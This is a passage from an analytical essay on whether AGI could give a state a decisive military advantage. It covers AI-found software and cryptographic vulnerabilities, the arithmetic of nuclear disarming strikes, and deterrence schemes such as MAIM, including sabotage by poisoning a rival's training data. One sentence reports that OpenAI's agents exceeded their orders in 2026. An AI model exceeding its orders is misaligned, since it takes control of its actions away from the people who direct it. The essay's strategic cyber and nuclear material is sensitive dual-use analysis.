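Claude Mythos Preview is the closest publicly known example to Mitre's scenario. When announcing it in April, Anthropic (2026) said that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos had found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. It gave access to about 50 organizations so they could repair important software first, and in June it added about 150 more, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

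Those first partners found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) also reports on a separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical severity. By late May, people had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. About 91% of those checked were real, but only 62% were as serious as Mythos had estimated. If the unchecked ones hold up at the same rate, the search found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

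Mythos was also the first model to complete both of the British AI Security Institute's simulations of a multistep cyberattack. This is better evidence of military value than a count of flaws, because an attacker has to combine many steps. But designers normally make sure that a simulated attack can be completed, and an attack on a real military network might be impossible.

The US government tested Mythos on its own classified systems, and the model identified vulnerabilities within hours, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official who described the test added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. Senator Mark Warner had made a much stronger claim at a hearing, that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He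 attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and Cyber Command.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that the test was a red-team exercise, in which friendly testers play the attacker. Such testers sometimes start with access that a foreign attacker would first have to gain. Even if Warner's version is right, breaking into a system is enough for spying, but a military attack must also make the system fail at a chosen moment.

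Some officials and analysts already describe these models as extremely powerful weapons. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Gordon Goldstein calls Mythos Preview the most powerful cyber weapon in history. He also cites a report that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers at the NSA to work on offensive operations. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared AI's capabilities to "digital nuclear weapons", according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it*. Outsiders can't check how well Mythos works against foreign armed forces, because governments keep the results of such operations secret.

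Anthropic did not have this level of ability to itself for long. On 1 September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). OpenAI at first gave only trusted testers access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so even correctly written programs are vulnerable. The companies told the US government, withheld their methods and said that the public faced no immediate threat. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and should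 also resist future quantum computers.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a new and valid discovery affecting algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it and thought it would remain "the domain of national security".

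A state that could break an enemy's codes might read its orders, as the Allies did in the Second World War, and perhaps forge new ones. It might also read old messages that it had stored in encrypted form. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). This could be an enormous advantage in a war, but the state would still need forces that could act on what it learned.

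AI's results in cryptography quickly became more practical. In July, just over four months before the December announcement, Mythos weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, and improved attacks on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

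The new codes may not be safe forever either. Shortly before the December announcement, Anthropic published unrelated research that slightly weakened the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the method poses no practical threat but left Anthropic somewhat less confident in the standards' long-term security. Armed forces may therefore need equipment that lets them change codes more than once.

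A government that learns of such a weakness has to choose between attack and defense. It can keep the weakness secret and read a rival's messages, but its own banks and armed forces then remain exposed to anyone else who finds it. Warning them to change their codes also alerts the rival. On 2 December the NSA publicly urged the most sensitive American networks to change their codes immediately, which also gave China a good reason to change its own quickly.

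### From a flaw to a disabled army

Past cyberattacks caused real damage, but the victims usually recovered or found a substitute quickly.

| Attack | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | Destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Cut off about 225,000 customers | Staff restored power within six hours, partly by hand |
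| NotPetya, June 2017 | Caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide | The shipping company Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems, some of which Ukraine's forces used | Replacement Starlink terminals began arriving within days |

These attackers did not have an AI like Mythos, and most were not trying to disable a whole army. AI would help with some of their difficulties much more than with others.

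Armed forces keep many important computers off the internet. The Stuxnet worm reached an isolated network in Iran, apparently because someone carried it in on a portable drive. An AI might write such a program in minutes, but it would still need a spy, a supplier or some other route into each isolated network, so a country's access to these networks would not grow in step with its programming capacity.

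The effects of a cyberattack are uncertain, because an attacker can rarely rehearse on the real target and a routine update may change the target the day before the attack. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread around the world and hit Russian companies too. AI could build better replicas for practice, but only of systems it knew enough about. AI might also exceed its orders, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026.

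In a campaign called Volt Typhoon, Chinese hackers kept undetected access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years before US agencies exposed them. But a strike on a whole country would require far more break-ins. If defenders had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing each one, and the chances were independent, the probability that 100,000 break-ins all stayed hidden would be less than 1 in 20,000. A single discovery might lead defenders to search everywhere else, even though it would not reveal the whole plan.

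The victim can also repair its systems. Suppose a strike disables 80% of an army's networks and technicians restore half of those still down each day. After three days, 10% are still down, and after a week less than 1%. The attacker could gain a great deal if its invasion fleet was ready to land on the first day, but almost nothing if the fleet needed two weeks to prepare. An AI that kept attacking during the repairs could extend the disruption, but the defenders could disconnect some systems and go back to radios, paper and couriers.

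The NSA's classified internal network went down in November 2026, which was a small test of the agency's backups. The agency blamed routine maintenance and said its most important functions kept working, according to the Associated Press report *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (Tucker and Toropin, 2026). JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the American air traffic system also had failures within days of the outage. Officials found no evidence of an attack. In a crisis with China, a government might have mistaken the same failures for the start of a first strike.

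Finally, many attacks work only once, because the victim can study what happened and fix the flaw, so attackers have tended to save their best ones. A model that finds thousands of flaws makes this less of a problem, but if an attack causes the attacker to lose access to the victim's systems, that access may be much harder to replace than the flaw.

### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The same model can find software flaws for an attacker or for the people who maintain the software. Defenders can read all of their own code and have the right to change it, but they have to fix every dangerous flaw, while an attacker may need only a few that remain. Much of the outcome therefore depends on how long repairs take.

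Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. By late May, however, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Many of those reports were recent, and Anthropic had probably not counted every patch, but some maintainers were so overloaded that they asked the company to slow down. Businesses using another Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. They were faster largely because they were repairing their own code.

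Finding flaws faster can make software less safe at first. If AI finds 50 serious flaws a month in a warship's software and each repair takes two weeks to reach the ship, about 25 known flaws are unrepaired at any time, compared with about 300 if each repair takes six months. The number should eventually fall as the software runs out of flaws, provided new code does not add them as quickly as AI finds them.

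Military equipment is often slow to be updated. The Pentagon still uses aircraft designed in the 1950s, and some old machines are hard to hack because they contain few computers or crews can work them by hand. The greater danger comes from equipment that is connected to networks but cannot accept new software. The NSA has told operators to identify equipment they cannot patch, and warns that they may never be able to secure some of what they buy today. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers had routinely found critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems then under development.

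Organizations will replace vulnerable codes at similarly uneven rates. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, and Whitehouse said that such cryptography already protected about 70% of British internet traffic. Otto reports that US federal agencies have until 2030, although new national security equipment must meet the standard from January 2027. Chinese AI is perhaps six or seven months behind in hacking, so China could find the same weaknesses years before the American government finishes replacing its codes. Slow repairs make a cyberattack more dangerous, but also make it less likely that only the leader could carry one out.

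A bigger gap in AI capability would favor the attacker, because the leader's model could find flaws that the follower's model could not. Formal verification might protect the follower. It uses mathematics to prove that a program can't misbehave in a specified way, and a correct proof holds however intelligent the attacker is.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years. Claude also found bugs that had escaped notice for years. Some of the guarantees cover only test programs with inputs up to a certain size. *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, an article by Galois, a company that works on verification, argues that AI could extend such proofs until security no longer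 depends on racing to patch bugs.

But *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cautions that a proof covers only the properties and the model of the software that someone chose to check. It doesn't protect against a bribed technician or a chip flaw that the model left out. The weaknesses announced in December were in the mathematics of a cryptographic scheme, so proving that a program implemented the scheme correctly would not have revealed them. Proofs could make a follower much safer, but it would need to apply them to old military software whose designers may have retired.

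AI will probably help attackers more at first and defenders more later. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that the letter also described a "defenders' window" for fixing flaws that had built up over years. A first strike would be most tempting during this period, before the fixes reach the armed forces.

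### How close is a disabling first strike?

Mitre's wonder weapon, a "splendid first cyber strike," is more believable after 2026 than when he described it. AI can now find serious flaws, including in classified systems, faster than many organizations can repair them. But a monopoly on that ability looks less likely, because OpenAI reached a similar level within five months of Anthropic's announcement and a Chinese open-weight model could soon build complete attacks too.

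No public evidence shows that AI has disabled a large part of an armed force. This is only weak reassurance, because a government that had prepared such a strike would hide it. Better evidence would come from an exercise in which AI, starting with no inside access, shut down many different military networks at once and kept them down while experienced crews tried to restore them.

For now, a cyberattack is more likely to decide a war as the opening of a conventional attack than by itself. A few days of confusion among Taiwan's defenders might be enough for a Chinese invasion to succeed if the fleet were already at sea. To be decisive against a nuclear power, the attack would also have to prevent retaliation.

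## Could AGI overcome nuclear deterrence?

A country that can still destroy a few of its enemy's cities does not have to surrender, so overcoming nuclear deterrence is the hardest step in the argument that AGI would give a decisive advantage. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon points out that the United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and a vastly larger economy, but it can't safely invade the country and has not made it stop developing nuclear weapons.

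Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. AGI could make a country much stronger in a conventional war. But to force a nuclear power to give up something it considers vital, the country would have to remove that power's ability to raise the risk of nuclear war.

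Nuclear deterrence has never prevented every war. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to use them there would not have been believable. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect a country with AGI could win many more proxy wars of this kind, even if no nuclear arsenal became vulnerable. A United States that lost the AGI race might no longer be able to police the world, but it could still defend its own territory.

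Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could find a rival's submarines and mobile launchers, sabotage its nuclear forces with mouse-sized drones, and shoot down any remaining missiles. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, doubt this in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?*, a 2025 article in Foreign Affairs. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they explained that to overcome deterrence, an attacker would have to destroy all the weapons, stop the order to fire them, or intercept them in flight.

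### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. The table assumes that an attacker has the same chance of destroying each warhead, regardless of what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
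|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 54% |
| 99.99% | 0.06 | 94% |

For a 99% chance of destroying the whole arsenal, the attacker could afford to miss only about one warhead in 60,000.

A surprise attack in peacetime would be easier than this suggests. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from their missiles, and had deployed perhaps 34. One bomb on a storage site might destroy dozens. If the attacker could deal with the storage sites and had to hit only the 34 deployed warheads separately, a 99% chance of destroying each would give it a 71% chance of destroying them all. But China is moving toward keeping more of its weapons ready to fire.

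The assumption that each warhead's fate is independent matters even more. If an attack had a 30% chance of paralyzing China's whole command system until the attacker had destroyed every weapon, the chance of avoiding retaliation would be at least 30% instead of 0.2%, which makes the command system an attractive target.

But a shared failure, such as software that mistook every decoy for a real launcher, could ruin the attack. A strike with a 99% chance of destroying everything and a 1% chance of destroying nothing also leaves six survivors on average. The attacker would escape retaliation 99 times in 100 and face the entire arsenal the other time.

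Strategists disagree about how many surviving warheads are enough to deter an attack. Many academics think even a small chance of losing several cities would stop any sane leader. American policy has long put some value on limiting damage, since losing two cities is much less terrible than losing 20. On that view, AI that reduced the number of surviving warheads from 60 to six would matter a great deal, even if it could never guarantee zero. It might make American threats more believable in a crisis, but six warheads could still kill millions of people.

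### Submarines

China has six nuclear missile submarines, and one may be on patrol with nuclear warheads nearly all the time. Each can carry 12 missiles, so an attacker that destroyed all of China's other nuclear weapons but missed this submarine would still risk nuclear retaliation.

Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mainly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels far underwater, but changes in temperature and salt content bend it, the seabed reflects it, and ships and storms add noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009, apparently without either crew hearing the other.

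AI could combine faint evidence of a submarine from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar satellites that scan the surface for its wake. Pimpale proposes adding satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light and might detect submarines down to 200 meters in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. This plan uses known physics and does not require superintelligence. Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle and that AI could greatly reduce it by the mid-2030s.

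Searching the ocean would still take many drones. If each could hear a quiet submarine 5 kilometers away, it would cover about 79 square kilometers, and watching 10 million square kilometers would take about 127,000 drones. Robot factories might be able to build that many. But Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home than American ones, in a smaller area where China's navy could find and remove the drones. China could also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to mislead the drones. Fearon reports a suggestion that countries worried about their submarines being tracked at sea could put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China.

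Aschenbrenner's argument has some historical support. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. Such an advantage could return, but Winter-Levy says the Navy's tracking never came close to making a complete disarming strike possible. He also cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

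### Mobile launchers and silos

Mobile missile launchers are large trucks, and they are probably easier for AI to find than submarines. Governments already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study, and China's parades of its launchers through Beijing provide plenty of pictures for training AI.

The attacker also has to hit the launcher before it drives away. If the launcher travels at 40 kilometers an hour and the attacking missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometers. If the missile takes ten minutes, the circle shrinks to about 140 square kilometers. Faster missiles therefore help about as much as better sensors, and a satellite that could guide the missile in flight would help even more.

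The defender has cheap countermeasures, including tunnels, nets over roads, and short drives at night or under cloud. A country with 100 truck-mounted launchers and 900 convincing decoys would force the attacker to target all 1,000. AI might learn to recognize the decoys, but the defender could use its own AI to improve them, and the attacker would never be sure that it had identified them all.

The best evidence that nuclear forces are already becoming vulnerable is in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They argue that countries have protected their weapons mainly by hardening and hiding them, and that more accurate missiles and better sensors have undermined both methods. They estimate that an American submarine-launched warhead had a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and an 80% chance in 2017. If two warheads were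 aimed at each silo and each succeeded or failed independently, the chance would have been 17% in 1985 and 96% in 2017.

These changes happened without AGI, so today's arsenals may not stay safe by themselves. Greater accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. Drawing on Lieber and Press, Pimpale suggests that a disarming strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could make a leader more willing to order it.

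Lieber and Press's evidence is strongest for silos, whose positions an attacker knows. Even there, a 96% chance of destroying each silo is well short of what the attacker needs. The Pentagon believes that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silo fields. At that rate, an attack on 100 silos would leave four intact on average and would have less than a 2% chance of destroying them all. China might also fire the missiles before the attack arrived.

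### Tiny drones and paralyzed commanders

Aschenbrenner's mouse-sized drones would avoid some of these problems by reaching the weapons before the war began. They could not carry much fuel or explosive, so someone would have to bring them close to their targets, and they would have to disable a weapon by damaging something small, such as a cable or a hinge. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, considers drones that use small explosions to block missiles from launching. He thinks such an attack would probably be incomplete and could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. (ASI means artificial superintelligence.)

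In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled more than 100 ordinary drones into Russia in trucks and used them to damage or destroy bombers at bases thousands of kilometers from the front. The attack shows that small, cheap machines can reach part of a nuclear arsenal. But the bombers were parked in the open, and at least one of the planned attacks failed. Drones launched from trucks also could not have reached submarines at sea.

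Paralyzing the command system looks easier, because an attacker with AI could try hacking it. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to threaten command systems, and thinks even a delay might give the attacker time to find more launchers. But the American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, including radars, satellites and aircraft. Some command bunkers are about 700 meters underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit.

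Isolated computers and simple technology also help the defender. Goldstein and Salib point out that a nuclear warhead needs no computer to explode and that hackers can't directly reach weapons that are not on a network. Fearon suggests protecting orders with printed tables of random codes. If each side uses a code only once and keeps it secret, no amount of intelligence can break it. The mathematical weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December would therefore not matter, but an attacker could still bribe a guard or jam the radio.

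Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed. An attacker would have to disable these arrangements too, and might not know they existed.

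### Intercepting the survivors

With a good missile defense, the attacker would not have to find every warhead. If it destroyed 99% of China's warheads and intercepted 90% of the rest, the chance that none got through would be 54%, the same as if it had destroyed 99.9% on the ground and had no missile defense.

Today's missile defenses are much too small. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* estimates that each has about a 55% chance of success. If the United States fired four at each incoming warhead, and the shots were independent, it would stop about 96% of the warheads it fired at, but it would run out of interceptors after 11 warheads. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. In this simple model, just ten per warhead would raise the success rate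 above 99.9%.

In practice, interceptors do not fail independently, because a decoy that fools one may fool them all. A light balloon can travel through space alongside a warhead because there is no air to slow it down. AI could help tell the two apart, but China would try to keep accurate examples out of the training data.

Cost also limits missile defense. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker cannot afford to intercept a large arsenal. Pimpale thinks AI might bring the interceptor down to $100,000 by automating design, testing and paperwork, while a rival without such AI still paid $1 million for a missile. This would reverse one of the main economic advantages of nuclear weapons. But if the rival adds ten decoys at $10,000 each, the missile costs $1.1 million, and so does firing one interceptor at each of the 11 objects, which removes much of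 the attacker's advantage.

Aschenbrenner points to Israel and its allies, which reportedly stopped 99% of about 300 Iranian missiles and drones in April 2024. About half of these were slow drones, which are far easier to hit than a warhead arriving from space. Even at that interception rate, three of 300 nuclear weapons would get through, and they could destroy three cities.

### No chance to rehearse

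A country can test some parts of a disarming strike. Its navy can have an AI predict an enemy submarine's movements, then check whether the submarine returns to port when expected. An AI that was right for two years would earn some trust. But no country could practice destroying every submarine, silo, launcher and command post within a few minutes, and a rehearsal against the enemy's real computers might look like the start of the attack.

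Fearon doubts that even an AGI could reliably estimate the plan's chance of success, because it would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody had tried together. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's output that gave the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to order hundreds or even thousands of nuclear launches based on that output.

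This argument is weaker if the leader's AI has already been right about many surprising things, or if the president thinks war is certain anyway. It also depends on human caution, and leaders sometimes take terrible risks. But it does not depend on any limit to what AI can invent, so it is harder to dismiss than an argument based on the range of today's sonar.

### Who adapts faster?

Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI gives the leader new capabilities faster than its rivals can protect their weapons. That might happen in an intelligence explosion, at least for a while, and he and Lalwani acknowledge that this could change their conclusion.

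A rival would probably notice large construction projects. Pimpale's plan includes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, and he estimates that a disarming capability would take two to five years to build once a country had a large enough lead in AI. If the United States led by only seven months, China would probably have similar AI long before the United States finished building. Pimpale replies that the leading country could disguise weapons as something else, such as data centers in space, and could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could think of another.

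Better software is harder for a rival to notice than a missile shield. If AI suddenly let a government learn much more from satellite images and intercepted messages it already had, the rival might not know that its launchers were no longer hidden. This is a more realistic danger from a short lead in AI than a finished missile shield, though the software would not solve the problem of finding submarines.

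A defender without AGI can still dig tunnels, build decoys and move its launchers more often. Whether it does so in time depends partly on how seriously its government takes the threat. The Soviet Union, for example, was slow to realize how well the United States could follow Soviet submarines.

### The defender's answers

A country that fears for its deterrent has many ways to strengthen it, but most of them make an accidental war more likely.

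| Answer | How it helps | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build more warheads | With 1,240 warheads instead of 620, and a 99.9% chance of losing each, the chance of losing them all falls from 54% to 29% | The rival builds more as well |
| Launch on warning | The missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm starts a nuclear war |
| Let local commanders fire | Killing the country's leaders does not prevent retaliation | An officer fires by mistake or without good reason |
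| Automate retaliation | Nobody has to send an order | A fault sets it off |
| Use new delivery systems | They avoid defenses built against ordinary missiles | The rival cannot easily tell what is coming, or from where |

Several countries are already doing some of this, mostly for reasons unrelated to AGI. Kristensen and Korda report that China now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, and is developing an early-warning system. In October 2025, Russia claimed successful tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and of Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that can cross an ocean. Fearon adds that a desperate state could hide small nuclear bombs inside its rival's territory, as drug smugglers hide their cargo. No missile shield would stop the bombs, but an accident or a theft could destroy a city in peacetime.

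A country that already has good radars and satellites can adopt launch on warning quickly, but the policy leaves very little time to think. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed a training exercise into the system. Officers had time to check the satellites and radars, which showed no attack, because a land-based missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about half an hour to arrive. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometers in ten minutes, while leaders need at least 15 minutes to assess an attack and order a response. A government facing such missiles might shorten the checks or hand the decision to a machine.

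AI could also make warnings more reliable by comparing evidence from many sensors. But a government that feared its rival's AI would have reason to wonder whether the rival had tampered with those sensors.

### When the fear is false

Much of this danger would exist even if AGI could never disarm a nuclear power. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to find missile submarines could make a country less confident that it could retaliate. A convincing rumor of such AI might have a similar effect, because no government can prove that its submarines are still hidden.

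Fearon thinks a planned attack out of the blue is unlikely and worries more about fear on both sides in a crisis. During a confrontation over Taiwan, China might send its launchers out of their garrisons and mount warheads on more missiles because it feared American AI could find the launchers. By the earlier arithmetic, this would make a disarming strike much harder. American leaders who had hoped to limit the damage from a nuclear war might therefore feel they had to strike before China finished. Knowing this, Chinese leaders might fire first, or attack American AI projects long before any crisis.

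Public claims about AGI can add to this fear. A Chinese official who reads that superintelligence will "preemptively take out" nuclear deterrents cannot easily tell whether this is a former OpenAI researcher's forecast or an American plan. Lalwani advises governments to speak carefully about being first to a wonder weapon, since a rival might believe them and put its missiles on higher alert.

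## Would a rival wait to be overtaken?

A government that expected a rival's AGI to be decisive would have a strong reason to stop the rival from building it, while one that expected only slightly better weapons could wait and build its own. This is a problem for those who advocate getting AGI first, because a stronger case for doing so also makes the attempt more dangerous.

Suppose a government counts being dominated as a loss of 100 and thinks sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it. If it puts the risk of domination at 10%, sabotage reduces its expected loss by 5, which might justify a discreet cyberattack but not a war. If it puts the risk at 80%, sabotage reduces the expected loss by 40, and bombing a data center might start to look reasonable. The government could also wait for better evidence, but only while the rival's project was still vulnerable.

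An American exercise offers some evidence that people reason this way. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive US response, one that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. But people who already tend to favor aggressive responses may also be more likely to believe in a first-mover advantage.

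### The commitment problem

The United States could promise not to abuse its lead, but a state that is growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will keep its word once nobody can force it to. Political scientists call this the commitment problem, and Fearon made it central to the study of war in a 1995 article. The weakening state may prefer to fight now, even if a deal would leave both sides better off, because the deal depends on the rising state behaving well later.

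China would have no way to enforce the deal that Aschenbrenner would offer it. Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers a technical solution. The United States could give its AI a rule that it must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor without the same rule. China would have to verify that the rule was there and that no other system lacked it, and Delaney suspects that Washington would not want to accept such a strict limit.

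He also points out that the United States might choose not to use its advantage, because it could still lose trade, resources and perhaps some cities in overpowering China. This is reassuring only while the likely losses stay high, and superintelligence might reduce them. China would probably trust a large shipment of advanced chips more than any promise, but the chips would also shrink the American lead.

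States have sometimes attacked a rival's weapons program before it produced a weapon. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. In 1963 and 1964, when China was close to getting the bomb, the United States considered an attack and sounded out Moscow about cooperating, but decided against it. No country is known to have bombed a nuclear-armed state to stop a weapons program, so a Chinese strike on American data centers would have no known precedent.

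### Gradual and abrupt advantage

Pruet and colleagues imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to keep rough parity. The follower can attack the leader's AI projects or wait.

In their first case, AI improves gradually as a country puts more resources into it, much as the normal technology view expects. The follower would lose more by attacking than by waiting, so it waits. In their second case, AI improves abruptly and quickly gives the leader a decisive advantage, and the follower may expect that outcome to be worse than a war. A follower is also less likely to attack if it thinks it has time to respond.

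Pruet and colleagues also describe a case between these, "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few areas. This fits 2026 well, when AI made a leap in hacking but no known leap in finding submarines. A rival might respond to a leap in hacking by repairing its software rather than attacking. But Pruet and colleagues observe that the best models have tended to improve at many tasks together, so a government might take a jump in one area as a sign of others it could not see.

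### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers can already deter each other from seeking dominance through AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that feared a rival's project could take increasingly serious steps:

1. Its spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage it, for example by tampering with the training data so that the finished model disappoints.
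3. Open cyberattacks disable a data center's cooling or a nearby power plant.
4. Missiles or bombs destroy data centers.
5. The state threatens targets unrelated to AI, or widens the conflict.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that bombing would probably be unnecessary. It expects deterrence to be stable because sabotaging an advanced AI project is easier than protecting one, and no government would have a reason to start a bid for dominance that would end in ruin. To make deterrence safer, the paper advises governments to build data centers far from cities, explain in advance how they would respond to different actions, and develop inspections that could show a project was harmless.

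Sabotage could also make sense against a rival with good intentions, since the rival might lose control of its AI. Promises of restraint would not help in that case, because the danger would come from a mistake.

AI Futures' *AI 2040* proposes that countries deliberately create a related arrangement. In its scenario, they delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research, let dozens of companies catch up, and enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction".

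### Objections to MAIM

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticized the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, written for RAND. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later answered their critics. Delaney collects the main arguments on both sides and adds some of his own.

An AI project has no obvious red line beyond which a rival would find it intolerable. The United States could add chips and automate research a little at a time, without taking a step large enough to justify an attack. One reply is that deterrence can work without an exact line. Russia does not know precisely what would make NATO countries shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that none of them ever would. China could also show where its limits were by starting with small attacks.

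In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would be good enough to justify starting a war. If 5% of large AI projects were real bids for dominance, and spies flagged 90% of those but also 10% of the harmless ones, about two-thirds of the alarms would be false.

Delaney counters that China spies well and American AI projects probably will not be secure enough to keep it out. An American government that wanted MAIM to work should therefore not give its AI projects the best possible security, because that would let China see less and might force it to use missiles instead of hackers. But weak security would also let China steal the models.

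Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. The leader could also move its work underground or spread training over many sites. Delaney notes that computing is still very centralized and that moving it would take money and time, and the delay might let China catch up. An attacker could delay one large training run by hitting only a few buildings. Stopping automated researchers would be harder, since copies could run in many smaller data centers.

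An attack on an AI project could escalate, because the American government could not be sure that a missile heading for a data center in Virginia carried an ordinary warhead. Delaney's own list of possible attacks includes assassinating AI researchers and exploding a nuclear weapon high above the United States to destroy electronics. The RAND critics fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side watches the other with near paranoia. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side gains by striking first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike before its rival finishes its AI, and both sides have a reason to hurry because a rival that finishes in time may be able to block the strike.

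Threats to take the lower steps of the ladder are believable, but those steps, like Stuxnet, might cause only a short delay. The higher steps could do lasting damage, but threats to take them are hard to believe. Secret sabotage is also a poor deterrent, because a company that blames a failed training run on a bug doesn't learn what China will tolerate.

Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that events follow the theory. His estimates also imply a 17% chance that China causes the delay but the United States refuses to back down, which could lead to a major war.

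### Root's model of the race

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the race as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. In Root's version, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. The payoffs in this table are invented to show the structure, with the American result first.

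| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **The US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **The US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

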